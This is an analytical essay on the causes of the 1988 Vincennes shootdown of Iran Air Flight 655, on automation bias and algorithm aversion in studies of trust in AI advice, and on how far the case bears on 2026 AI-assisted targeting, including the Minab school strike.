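The ship was, however, well prepared by the Navy's ordinary measures. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported that the crew had done a full year of Aegis training, including simulated combat, and Fogarty rated the ship's training and readiness satisfactory. But the crew had never faced the pressure of a real battle. Senator John McCain told the paper that the error might indicate a need for more training in some areas.

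More experience might not have been enough, since Lustig had plenty and still passed on the false report without checking it. Ding thinks even the best crew could have struggled with the data in combat. He also notes that the research on reliable organizations drew largely on operations outside combat, where safety did not have to compete with fighting. There is also a risk of circular reasoning, because almost any crew that makes a terrible mistake will turn out afterwards to have lacked some habit of a reliable one.

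### The pursuit of the gunboats

All of these accounts take the gun battle as given. Rogers's critics think he should not have been in it.

Carlson's worries about the Vincennes went back to 2 June, the second day of its first Gulf patrol, when an Iranian frigate stopped a merchant ship to search it. Evans writes that Rogers took control of the Sides and wanted it to fall in behind the Iranian ship. Robert Hattan, then captain of the Sides, protested that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters agreed with Hattan, released the Sides from Rogers's control and told Rogers to back off and observe. Men on the Sides began calling the Vincennes "Robocruiser". In his later book about the shootdown, Rogers presented himself as the cautious one and dated the episode to 14 June, an error he later acknowledged.

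Evans's account of 3 July draws on data from the ship's computers, sworn testimony, and a video Navy journalists shot on the bridge. The Vincennes's helicopter had orders to stay at least four miles from the Iranian gunboats, but its pilot admitted under oath that he had gone within two or three miles. He reported taking fire. Rogers headed north at high speed, passed two Iranian boats that showed no hostility, and asked permission to fire on others he described as closing. He crossed into Iranian territorial waters about a minute later. Headquarters gave permission a minute after that, and the boats turned toward the American ships only in the following minute. The Vincennes then opened fire, and the Iranians' return fire fell hundreds of yards short.

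The official account reverses this sequence. In the summary of the Fogarty report, the boats turned first, the Americans took this as a sign of hostile intent, and Rogers then asked for permission. President Reagan told Congress the day after the shootdown that the ships had been in international waters. According to Evans, the time of the turn did not become public until Crowe mentioned it to a House committee in 1992.

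John Barry and Roger Charles published their Newsweek investigation, "Sea of Lies", the same month. *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* (Ghasemi, 2004) summarizes their charges as recklessness by Rogers and a cover-up by the government, and adds that Crowe admitted on ABC's Nightline that the ship had been in Iranian waters. The timings and the ship's position support the complaint that the government's public account was misleading, intentionally or not, but whether Rogers was reckless depends on what he knew and what his orders allowed.

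Rogers told Evans that he went north to bring the helicopter back under the protection of his missiles. Evans finds this hard to accept, because the helicopter could fly away at three times the ship's speed and was already within range of the ship's missiles. Rogers told another reporter that he lost contact with the helicopter beyond 15 miles. The rules let a captain defend himself at once, but Rogers said he asked permission to shoot because his training had taught him to.

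But Rogers did not act alone. The surface commander had sent him north that morning after the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery reported gunboats near merchant ships, and headquarters approved the shooting. The rules of engagement also allowed captains to fire before they were fired on. Ding cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who called these "hair trigger" rules a permissive cause of the disaster. Evans relies heavily on Carlson, who had to explain why he himself had stayed silent that morning.

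### Changing one thing at a time

One way to compare these accounts is to ask whether Rogers would more likely than not have held his fire if a single factor had been different and everything before it had stayed the same. The answers in the table are judgments, and the third column rates the evidence for each.

| The one change | Would Rogers probably not have fired? | Strength of evidence | Main reason |
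|---|---|---|---|
| The crew reports both the code and the altitude correctly | Yes | Moderate | Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired on the computer's data alone, but Crowe thought the errors weren't critical |
| The crew reports only the altitude correctly | Unclear | Moderate | Crist and Crowe disagreed, and the F-14 label would have remained |
| The display shows that the aircraft is climbing | Unclear | Weak | It helps only if someone looks at it and the altitude matters to Rogers |
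| RCA involves operators from the start | Unclear | Weak | Nobody knows which changes they would have won |
| The computer warns the crew when it changes a track number | Unclear | Weak | The underlying theory is itself in dispute |
| Rogers has several more minutes to decide | Yes | Moderate | Specialists on the Sides recognized the civilian code just as the missiles were leaving |
| A fully qualified officer supervises the operators | Unclear | Weak | This restores a check, but Lustig was qualified and did not check |
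| Rogers does not pursue the gunboats | Yes | Fairly strong | Without the battle, the aircraft looks less like part of an attack and the crew can attend to it |
| The airliner leaves on time | Yes | Strong | It passes before the shooting starts |

The design rows are weak because each depends on a chain of events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct altitude report had a 60% chance of stopping Rogers from firing, and that Jaffe's indicator had a 70% chance of producing one. The indicator would then have had a 42% chance of preventing the shootdown. If a better development process had a 70% chance of putting the indicator on the console, the process would have had about a 29% chance of preventing the shootdown through the indicator. Ding could fairly answer that a better process might also have fixed the range gate and the track numbers, which would raise its chances, though nobody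 can estimate by how much.

More than one of these explanations is correct. If the shootdown needed both a captain in a gun battle and false reports about an aircraft, removing either would have prevented it. Shares of causation therefore don't have to add up to 100%, and evidence that the pursuit mattered is not evidence that the display didn't. Some of the explanations also describe parts of the same chain of events. A poor altitude display could do harm only if the crew misread the altitude or failed to check it, and the gun battle made both more likely.

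A factor can also have contributed to the shootdown even if removing it would not have prevented it. The crew acted on the F-14 label, but if Crowe was right about that label, removing it would not have saved the airliner, because the aircraft would have been labeled "unidentified assumed hostile" instead.

Blame depends on what people knew, what they owed to others and whether they could reasonably have done better, so a factor can pass the test without anyone being to blame for it. The airliner's 27-minute delay passes as well as anything in the table, but nobody holds whoever caused it responsible for the 290 deaths.

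Crowe treated cause and blame as one question when he called Iran's actions "the proximate cause" of the accident and gave Iran the principal responsibility. The Iranian military had previously told the tower at Bandar Abbas about fighting nearby, but it gave Flight 655 no such warning. A warning might well have kept the airliner on the ground, so the failure to give one was probably a cause. It is much less clear whether that failure was negligent, because the Vincennes had opened fire only about four minutes before the airliner began its takeoff roll.

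Rochlin thought the Navy's tradition of holding a captain responsible for everything that happens on his ship had led investigators to ask whether Rogers acted properly on the information he had. He thought they should have asked how the situation had developed so badly and why the information was so far from the truth. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* remarked that the official verdict echoed what Crowe had said within hours of the shootdown, that the cruiser and its crew had performed properly. That verdict did not answer Rochlin's questions, even if nobody aboard deserved punishment.

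## Too much trust in the machine, or too little?

Writers on military AI cite the shootdown to warn against both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion. Automation bias means relying on a machine too much. It includes errors of commission (acting on a wrong output) and errors of omission (failing to act because no alert came). *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines algorithm aversion as discarding an algorithm in favor of one's own judgment despite evidence for relying on it.

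A person trusts a machine too much or too little when they know about an output that bears on their decision and give it more or less weight than its reliability justifies. A bad outcome alone doesn't show either bias. The two readings of the Vincennes shootdown differ on what the computer's output was.

### The crew that trusted the computer

Singer's *In the Loop?* (2009) presents the shootdown as a case of too much trust in the machine. In his account, Aegis marked the airliner with an icon that made it look like an F-14, and hence an "Assumed Enemy". The hard data showed that it was not a fighter, but the crew trusted the computer more, and none of the 18 people on the command crew would challenge it. Singer compares the case to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and concludes that the people in both had only veto power and were unwilling to use it.

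Scarry (2013), a blogger who opposes drone warfare, says *Wired for War* showed him the connection between Flight 655 and drone strikes. In his retelling, people see the computer as too "smart" for a human to second-guess. A personal blog is weak evidence about the Vincennes, but it shows how a reader has used Singer's account to argue about newer weapons.

Singer's version fits poorly with the Fogarty report, because the F-14 label came from a sailor and the words "assumed enemy" came from the task force's standing guidance. The hard data that Singer contrasts with the computer came from that same computer, so a crew that trusted the computer above everything else would have believed the aircraft was climbing. One officer did suggest the contact might be a commercial aircraft.

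Rogers asked headquarters for permission to fire and received it, contrary to Singer's claim that the crew could fire without asking senior officers only because the Navy had so much confidence in Aegis. Admiral Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense investigation that the rules letting captains fire first followed the 1987 attack on USS Stark and applied to commanders in general, not only those of Aegis ships.

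Singer's account resembles the first public suspicion. Before the findings leaked, Time asked how a network of radar and computers could have mistaken an airliner for a fighter. Investigators answered that question in August 1988.

Part of the over-trust reading is defensible. General Crist wrote that once the F-14 label was in the system it formed "a positive, authoritative identification". A guess is easier to doubt when someone calls it out across a room than when it appears on a screen, and some of the crew may have trusted the label more because the computer displayed it. But Lustig, Rogers's air-warfare adviser, testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", and he had relied on colleagues instead of checking his own readout.

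### The computer that recognized an airliner

Lustig's remark is the best quotation in the record for the opposite reading, that the crew trusted the machine too little, but proponents of that reading don't use it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the Vincennes in *What is Human in Judgment?* to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress.

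The claim comes from *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report also says that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft, but it criticizes the crew less harshly, saying they "did not seem to recognize the information". By 2026, this had become the more serious charge that the crew rejected the information.

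The CSET report cites the Fogarty report for other details of the incident, but for this one it cites *The Human-Machine Team Failed Vincennes* (Tingle, 2019), which the naval magazine *Proceedings* first published in July 2018. Tingle opens by asking why advanced technology and experienced people together made a fatal mistake, which attributes the failure to the combination of the two.

The primary source contradicts the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner. Crowe pointed out that identification fell to people, and he wrote that the sensors had given no clear information that the contact was not an F-14. He had reasons to defend the crew, and this seems too generous, since the steady climb was at least some evidence against an F-14. But even a critic of the crew would struggle to find a point at which the system identified an airliner.

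Aegis did have the aircraft's Mode III code, 6760, which did not rule out a military aircraft. According to Cox, the anti-air warfare coordinator, who was responsible for judging this evidence, accepted the report of a military code because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both kinds. He then had a sailor check the published flight schedule. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, Dubai was in a different time zone and Flight 655 was late. The coordinator reached the wrong answer, but he had looked for evidence that could have changed his mind.

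Fogarty's team had other reasons to treat transponder codes as weak proof of identity. The report's enclosures include a message that the American defense attaché's office in Muscat sent three weeks after the shootdown, with the subject line "Iranian aircraft mimics U.S. IFF squawks".

The machine gave the crew a rising altitude and an ambiguous code but no verdict, so they had no recommendation to obey or reject. They may still have trusted it too little in a narrower sense, since the ship's radar had the altitude right and a petty officer reported the opposite. The term "algorithm aversion" fits, loosely, only if he read the number and disbelieved it, and nobody established whether he did that, misread it or didn't look. *Moths to the Flame*, an online book with a chapter on computers in war, treats the case as an example of misreading, in which the computer is right but its displays are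 bad and officers in battle misunderstand its messages.

The crew's reliance on the system varied from one piece of information to the next.

| Information | Where it came from | What the crew did with it | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising altitude | The ship's radar | Reported a descent | Too little reliance, if anyone read the number and disbelieved it |
| Mode III code | The airliner's transponder | Thought an F-14 could be sending it | Neither bias |
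| Mode II code | Probably a military aircraft on the ground | Attributed it to the airliner | Too much reliance on one readout |
| F-14 tag | The crew | Mostly treated it as settled | Trust in colleagues, perhaps strengthened by the display |
| "Unknown assumed enemy" | Standing guidance | Applied it to the contact | Following orders |

A ship's combat system gives its crew many kinds of information, and the same crew can believe one readout too easily while ignoring a better one. Kahn and colleagues reason that someone who over-trusts an AI cannot also be averse to it, but that holds only for a single piece of advice.

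### Would automatic identification have helped?

An undated article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that on 3 July the crew classified Flight 655 by hand in a room overloaded with information. The article suggests it is "possible" that Aegis would have classed the aircraft as friendly in automatic mode.

The article supports this by stating that other air defense systems in the task force had automatically classed the airliner as friendly, but it gives no source. That claim doesn't fit what is known about USS Sides, the best documented case among the other ships. Its captain and crew judged the aircraft themselves, and according to Ghasemi they did so only seconds before the Vincennes launched its missiles.

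The article also conflates automatic firing with automatic identification. It defines automatic mode as the system firing at anything that meets its settings unless an operator stops it. Automatic firing might have killed the passengers sooner, but automatic identification, which labels a contact and leaves the firing to people, could have helped.

Aegis can automate some tasks through doctrine, the Navy's term for rules that the crew stores in the computer and switches on or off. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe one kind of rule that sends out transponder queries automatically within a chosen area, and another that labels a contact as friend, unknown or hostile based on its location, speed, course and transponder reply. Their description relies on a 1991 training manual and a 2003 thesis, so it does not prove exactly what the Vincennes could do in 1988. Fogarty's technical specialists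 did examine which doctrine the crew had entered and enabled, so the ship had rules of some kind.

The result for Flight 655 would have depended on the rules. The first rule in this table comes from the task force's guidance, and the others are simplified examples.

| Rule | Data it needs | Result for Flight 655 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything coming out of Iran is an assumed enemy | Where the track began | Assumed enemy | Gives every airliner from Bandar Abbas the same label |
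| A military code means hostile, anything else is unknown | Codes in the main track file | Unknown | An attacker can turn off his transponder |
| A Mode III code means harmless | The same codes | Harmless | Military aircraft use Mode III as well |
| Mode III, inside an air corridor, climbing steadily at an airliner's speed | Corridor boundaries and a history of altitude and speed | Probably harmless | A patient attacker could copy the profile |
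| The code matches a flight that controllers have reported | Live flight information from Iran | Harmless, if news of the delay got through | Depends on an adversary's cooperation |

A program that faithfully followed the standing guidance would have produced the first result, and more quickly than the crew did. Crist ordered a correction to that guidance after the shootdown. His endorsement also mentions the criteria for labeling an aircraft commercial, but most of that passage is blacked out in the published copy, so nobody can use the public record to test what result the ship's actual rules would have given for the flight.

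The best argument for The Cove's suggestion, which the article doesn't make, is that a rule reading from the main track file would not have repeated the identification supervisor's mistake, because that file held no military code for the airliner. That alone might have kept the F-14 label off the screens. But the rule would probably have left the contact "unknown", not "friendly", and by Crowe's reasoning that might have changed nothing.

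Under the more ambitious rules, looser criteria for "harmless" would protect more airliners but let more disguised attackers through. The Navy had reason to worry about both errors in July 1988, a year after an Iraqi jet had hit the Stark. A correct label would also have helped only if the crew believed it, and some experiments have now tested how people treat such labels.

### The West Point experiment

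In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues surveyed cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 students in a compulsory international relations course, offering bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

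Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They judged by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

In each round, the participant gave an answer, received advice from what the researchers described as an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training. In one of the nine conditions, the participant received no advice.

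Kahn and colleagues measured the two biases using only advice from the AI in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check it. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, compared with 45.1% for the public. Only the first difference is statistically significant.

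These percentages are easy to misread because the researchers divided both kinds of error by the same total. For cadets, 3.9% is 20 of 516 trials, and 44.4% is 229 of 516. Four of the nine conditions had AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The total therefore seems to include nearly all of them, whether the advice was right or wrong and whether it agreed with the cadet's first answer or contradicted it.

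About half the advice was wrong by design, which allows a rough recalculation.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice (estimated) | about 8% | about 18% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 | 718 |
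| As a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| As a share of trials with correct advice (estimated) | about 89% | about 90% |

The estimates of 8% and 18% agree with the paper's regression, which used only the 870 trials with wrong advice across both groups. It adjusted for age, sex, accuracy in practice, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The predicted rate of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The cadets did better on either measure, but 8.3% is the better estimate of how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

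The figures for rejection are much less informative. Taken literally, they would mean that both groups rejected correct advice nine times out of ten. The researchers probably counted everyone who got correct advice and did not switch answers as rejecting it, including people who had already answered correctly.

Cadets were right in 77% of the practice rounds and the public in 52%, which gives some idea of how much this matters. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, and nobody abandoned an answer the AI had just confirmed, then cadets would have rejected correct advice about 30 times out of 59 chances (roughly half) and the public about 304 times out of 382 (roughly 80%). These figures are guesses, because the later rounds were harder than the practice, but they suggest that the two groups could differ despite their nearly identical rates of 44.4% and 45.1%.

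It is also doubtful that ignoring the AI was a mistake, since its advice was right only about half the time, no better than chance. Participants didn't know this, but they had little evidence that the AI was reliable beyond a sentence about its testing. Horowitz and Kahn define aversion as discarding an algorithm despite evidence in its favor. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish participants' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answers.

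The cadets did respond to the sentence about testing. Over all the rounds with advice, they changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in training. For the public, the description made almost no difference (11.7% and 11.4%). In neither group did it matter significantly whether the adviser was an AI or a human. (The summary statistics in the same paper put overall switching about twice as high, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public.)

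Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain why the cadets did better. Cadets found AI more exciting than the public did but worried more about its dangers, and on balance they disagreed that it is more accurate than people, which seems a healthy combination. But neither background in AI nor accuracy in practice had a significant effect in the regression. The cadets' better performance could have come from their training, their selection, or their greater familiarity with tasks like this one, and the researchers say they can't prove the cause.

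The participants were also students answering a survey, which took the cadets a median of 12 minutes, and they were not under fire. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had spread widely. Because the advice stated whether an aircraft was friendly or an enemy, the experiment is better evidence about software that recommends targets than about the Vincennes, where the computer gave no such advice.

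### The nine-country study

The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn, who surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Each sample was representative of the country's adults, except in Russia and China, where it covered only city residents.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to vary with knowledge of it, because people who know nothing about a technology tend to fear it, people who know a little tend to overestimate both it and themselves, and people who know a lot have learned where it fails. They report that, as expected, people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little more showed automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those with the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and how the adviser's competence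 was described.

The upper end of the curve should be read with caution. Only 25 of the 9,000 people surveyed answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so Horowitz and Kahn gave knowledge less weight than experience and familiarity in their measure. People with a strong "background" were mostly those who had used AI or heard a lot about it, and few had shown that they understood it. Among the cadets, 33 of 236 got both questions right.

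Horowitz and Kahn defended surveying the public partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel use decision aids to identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from anyone else. In the West Point experiment, however, future officers followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. If that result holds up, surveys of the public probably exaggerate how often trained personnel follow bad advice. Neither study tested enlisted operators like the petty officers on the Vincennes.

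### How organizations set the level of trust

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that individual psychology only partly explains how much people trust a machine, because an organization can also teach its people to trust a system or to doubt it. They compare the Navy's Aegis with the Army's Patriot. Both can identify contacts automatically, recommend which ones to engage and, if the crew allows it, fire without further approval, but the two services used them very differently.

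Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said that Patriot training consisted of rote drills. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita think this helped bias crews toward trusting the system, and that the friendly-fire deaths of 2003 were one result. The Navy, by contrast, assigned several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft and warned them that the equipment might be wrong. They could identify aircraft by hand even when their system was in an automatic mode. Their paper presents the Vincennes as evidence that an organization can lean toward human judgment and still have a disaster.

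Lustig's testimony supports their description of the Navy, as does Crowe's insistence that people, not Aegis, had to identify aircraft. But their clearest evidence of what the Navy taught is the training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown. The manual is also an odd example of healthy skepticism, because it tells officers that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning, and that if time is short and the right reply doesn't come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". An operator who followed that advice would distrust the machine and be more likely to shoot.

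Admiral Less and Commander Carlson also did not share the Navy's skepticism. Neither was aboard the Vincennes, and both deferred to Aegis. The Navy may have trained its operators to rely on their own judgment while other officers came to think highly of the system because of its reputation.

Two systems and a few accidents can't show how much of the difference was due to policy. Patriot crews had to deal with ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to decide, so the Army had a practical reason to automate regardless of its culture. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita do not claim that one approach is safer, and note that research prompted by the shootdown also blamed the Aegis interface and other biases of judgment.

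Their argument is a problem for experiments on individuals. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a service's procedures tell people to trust a system too much, the error belongs to the senior officers who wrote the procedures, and a survey of operators would not detect it. The same is true of procedures that encourage suspicion. An operator on the Vincennes who labeled a contact from Iran an assumed enemy was following the task force's instructions.

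## How far the comparison with today's AI targeting systems holds

The computer aboard the Vincennes never proposed a target, whereas armed forces now use software that picks out and ranks possible targets. Anyone who cites the shootdown as a warning about that software has to show that the warning applies to it.

### What the systems recommend, and to whom

The Pentagon's main AI targeting system is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 project to search drone footage for militant hideouts and has since been developed by Palantir. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into a single picture. Commanders can have it list targets of one kind, such as missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. It also proposes which unit should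 attack, with which munitions and from what direction. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

AI target recommendations go to the analysts, planners and commanders who prepare a campaign, not to a captain who thinks an aircraft is about to attack his ship. They are also used on a large scale. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that relies on Reuters reporting, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

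Reports disagree about what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did inside Maven in that war. Military Times reports that it ranked targets semi-autonomously and drafted legal justifications for the strikes, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The disagreement may be about who adds a point of interest to the target list. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and brought in other companies, and Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that Maven now includes Grok, a rival model.

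Commentators often mention two Israeli systems together, Lavender and Gospel. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lavender gives individuals a risk score based on phone and messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. Gospel proposes buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets, using drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data.

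Most public information about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, and Israel has played its software down, comparing it to a glorified Excel sheet. Israel also maintains that a human operator must approve every lethal action. Outsiders can't check how much thought operators give each approval, though this matters most for the comparison with the Vincennes.

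### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that the United States was, as NPR confirmed in an interview republished by WBOI (*New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026).

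No final official count of the dead exists, and reported figures range from 156 to at least 175. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) cites Minab's prosecutor, who gave a count of 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and independent investigators, who counted 157, including 123 children. WBOI reports that the investigative outlet Drop Site News put the toll at 156 or more, with the same numbers of children and teachers as the prosecutor, so those two counts may not be independent. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* attributes a figure of 168 to Iranian state media. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* traces the figure of at least 175, common in early coverage, to Iran's ambassador to the United Nations. The lower counts are easier to check because they break down the dead by age or occupation.

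The school stood on land that a naval unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) once occupied, less than 100 yards from a base the corps still used. The fullest account of how it became a target is NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that drew on accounts from more than two dozen current and former American officials. By 2017, walls separated the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls, but the main American targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

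An intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the targeting database, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. The Decoder, summarizing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected the record.

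The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This doesn't fit the rest of these accounts, because imagery of that age would date from about 2019, after the walls had gone up and the pitch had appeared. The pictures may have been older than reported, or too coarse. Somebody may also have looked at the school and failed to recognize it, in which case newer pictures alone might not have helped.

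Much less is known about the part AI played. Officials told Bloomberg that the site was entered into Maven with its old classification and that Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. Some personnel at U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the attack, had expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that others were responsible for the data and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said no evidence pointed to a fault in its software. It has reportedly since modified the software to look for such inconsistencies.

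Nobody has shown publicly whether Maven's ranking moved the school up the list or whether planners would have hit it on the first day anyway. It is also unclear whether a language model handled the record and whether CENTCOM carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. In March CENTCOM declined to comment on whether AI had a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* is right that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

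Pentagon investigators reportedly identified flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes of the Minab school strike. Their report might clarify parts of the comparison, but by mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had not released it, and officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Navy published much of the Fogarty report, along with a detailed timeline, within two months of the shootdown. Most public information about Minab comes from leaks, so any comparison between the two events is uneven.

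A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. According to Gulf News, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile aimed at the base. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

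The mission's account of the strike differs from the leaked one. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission reported that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg described an old label on an old list. Both accounts could be true, but if new intelligence about a commander prompted the strike, the old label explains less of it.

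### "Humans, not AI"

As early as 18 March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that the fault lay with the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, described the site as a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance, probably from a list that CENTCOM maintains and military lawyers examine. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, also calls the faulty data a "human – not machine – error".

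Time's 1988 headline, "Blaming Men Not Machines", would fit either of these accounts. There is no public evidence that equipment malfunctioned in either case. But the errors arose in nearly opposite ways. In 1988, Aegis had the correct altitude and a sailor reported the wrong one, so an officer who believed the altitude on his console would have been right. At Minab in 2026, the main database had the wrong label and the correct information was in an analyst's note, so an officer who believed the database would have bombed a school.

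The 1988 verdict also rested on better evidence, because Fogarty could compare testimony with recordings. Albergotti was writing 18 days after the strike, when the inquiry had barely begun, and he concluded too early that the speculation about AI was wrong. About six months later, officials told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike.

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and an internet search would have turned up the school. That may be true of software assigned that task, but Maven was already drawing on more than 150 data inputs, and the error still went undetected. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and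 recognizing a vehicle differs from noticing that a base has become a school, but they don't support much confidence in Albergotti's claim.

Neither way of dividing the blame works well for stored data. The IRGC label in the Minab case began as a human judgment, probably a correct one at the time, but years later planners received it as system output. The F-14 label on the Vincennes gained authority in the same way, but it was about four minutes old when Rogers fired, and the people responsible for it were in the room. The Minab label was roughly a decade out of date, and whoever had entered it had presumably left the process long before.

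The pace of the campaign is also hard to attribute to people or software alone. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which compressed the time for finalizing targets. People set the pace, so it is accurate to call the haste a human error. But they could set it that high, and believed the schedule was possible, because Maven had cut hours of work to minutes.

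One strong argument for blaming the humans is still that this kind of error is older than AI. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA picked out the wrong building, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. A wrong entry on a target list can get people killed even when no software ranks the targets. Nothing published so far supports blaming the machine alone, since no one has shown that Maven altered the label or malfunctioned.

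Lawfare argues that the real problem is the Pentagon's deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it included AI. This argument is useful because it points to decisions that particular people made, such as leaving the analyst's tool unconnected to the targeting database and cutting CENTCOM's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. But Lawfare sets the software aside too quickly. If planners believed that Maven would catch stale data, the software changed the process by giving them a reason not to check.

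Responsibility can be assigned before the causes are known. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, a charge that does not depend on how much Maven contributed. Military Times quotes Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former CENTCOM director of intelligence, as saying that a commander "will ultimately be held responsible — not a machine or a software engineer." The Vincennes case gives some reason to doubt this prediction, since the Navy disciplined nobody for the false report.

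### Point by point

Albergotti compares Minab with accidents involving self-driving cars, which he thinks crash less often than human drivers but can lose public support after a single death. Testing that analogy would require the rates of wrongful strikes with and without Maven, which nobody has published. The Vincennes is a closer comparison in one respect, because in both cases people approved an attack based on a wrong label, but it is a much more distant one in other respects.

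In the table, "the precedent" means the warning that human approval may fail to catch a mistaken recommendation. A difference strengthens the precedent if it makes such a failure more likely today, and weakens it if it removes one of the reasons for the failure in 1988.

| Difference | USS Vincennes | Planned strikes with AI | Effect on the precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and danger | Under four minutes, during a gun battle | Days or years of preparation, away from the target | Weakens it |
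| Object of the decision | One moving aircraft | Often a fixed site on a long list | Weakens it, since people can check a fixed site in advance |
| Kind of evidence | A measured altitude, which was right | Stored labels and inferred scores, which may be wrong | Strengthens it |
| Source of the recommendation | An officer the captain knew | Software that works from people's records | Weakens it somewhat |
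| Questions | The captain could ask his adviser | Some software answers questions, from the same data | Changes little |
| Decisions per reviewer | One | Possibly hundreds | Strengthens it |

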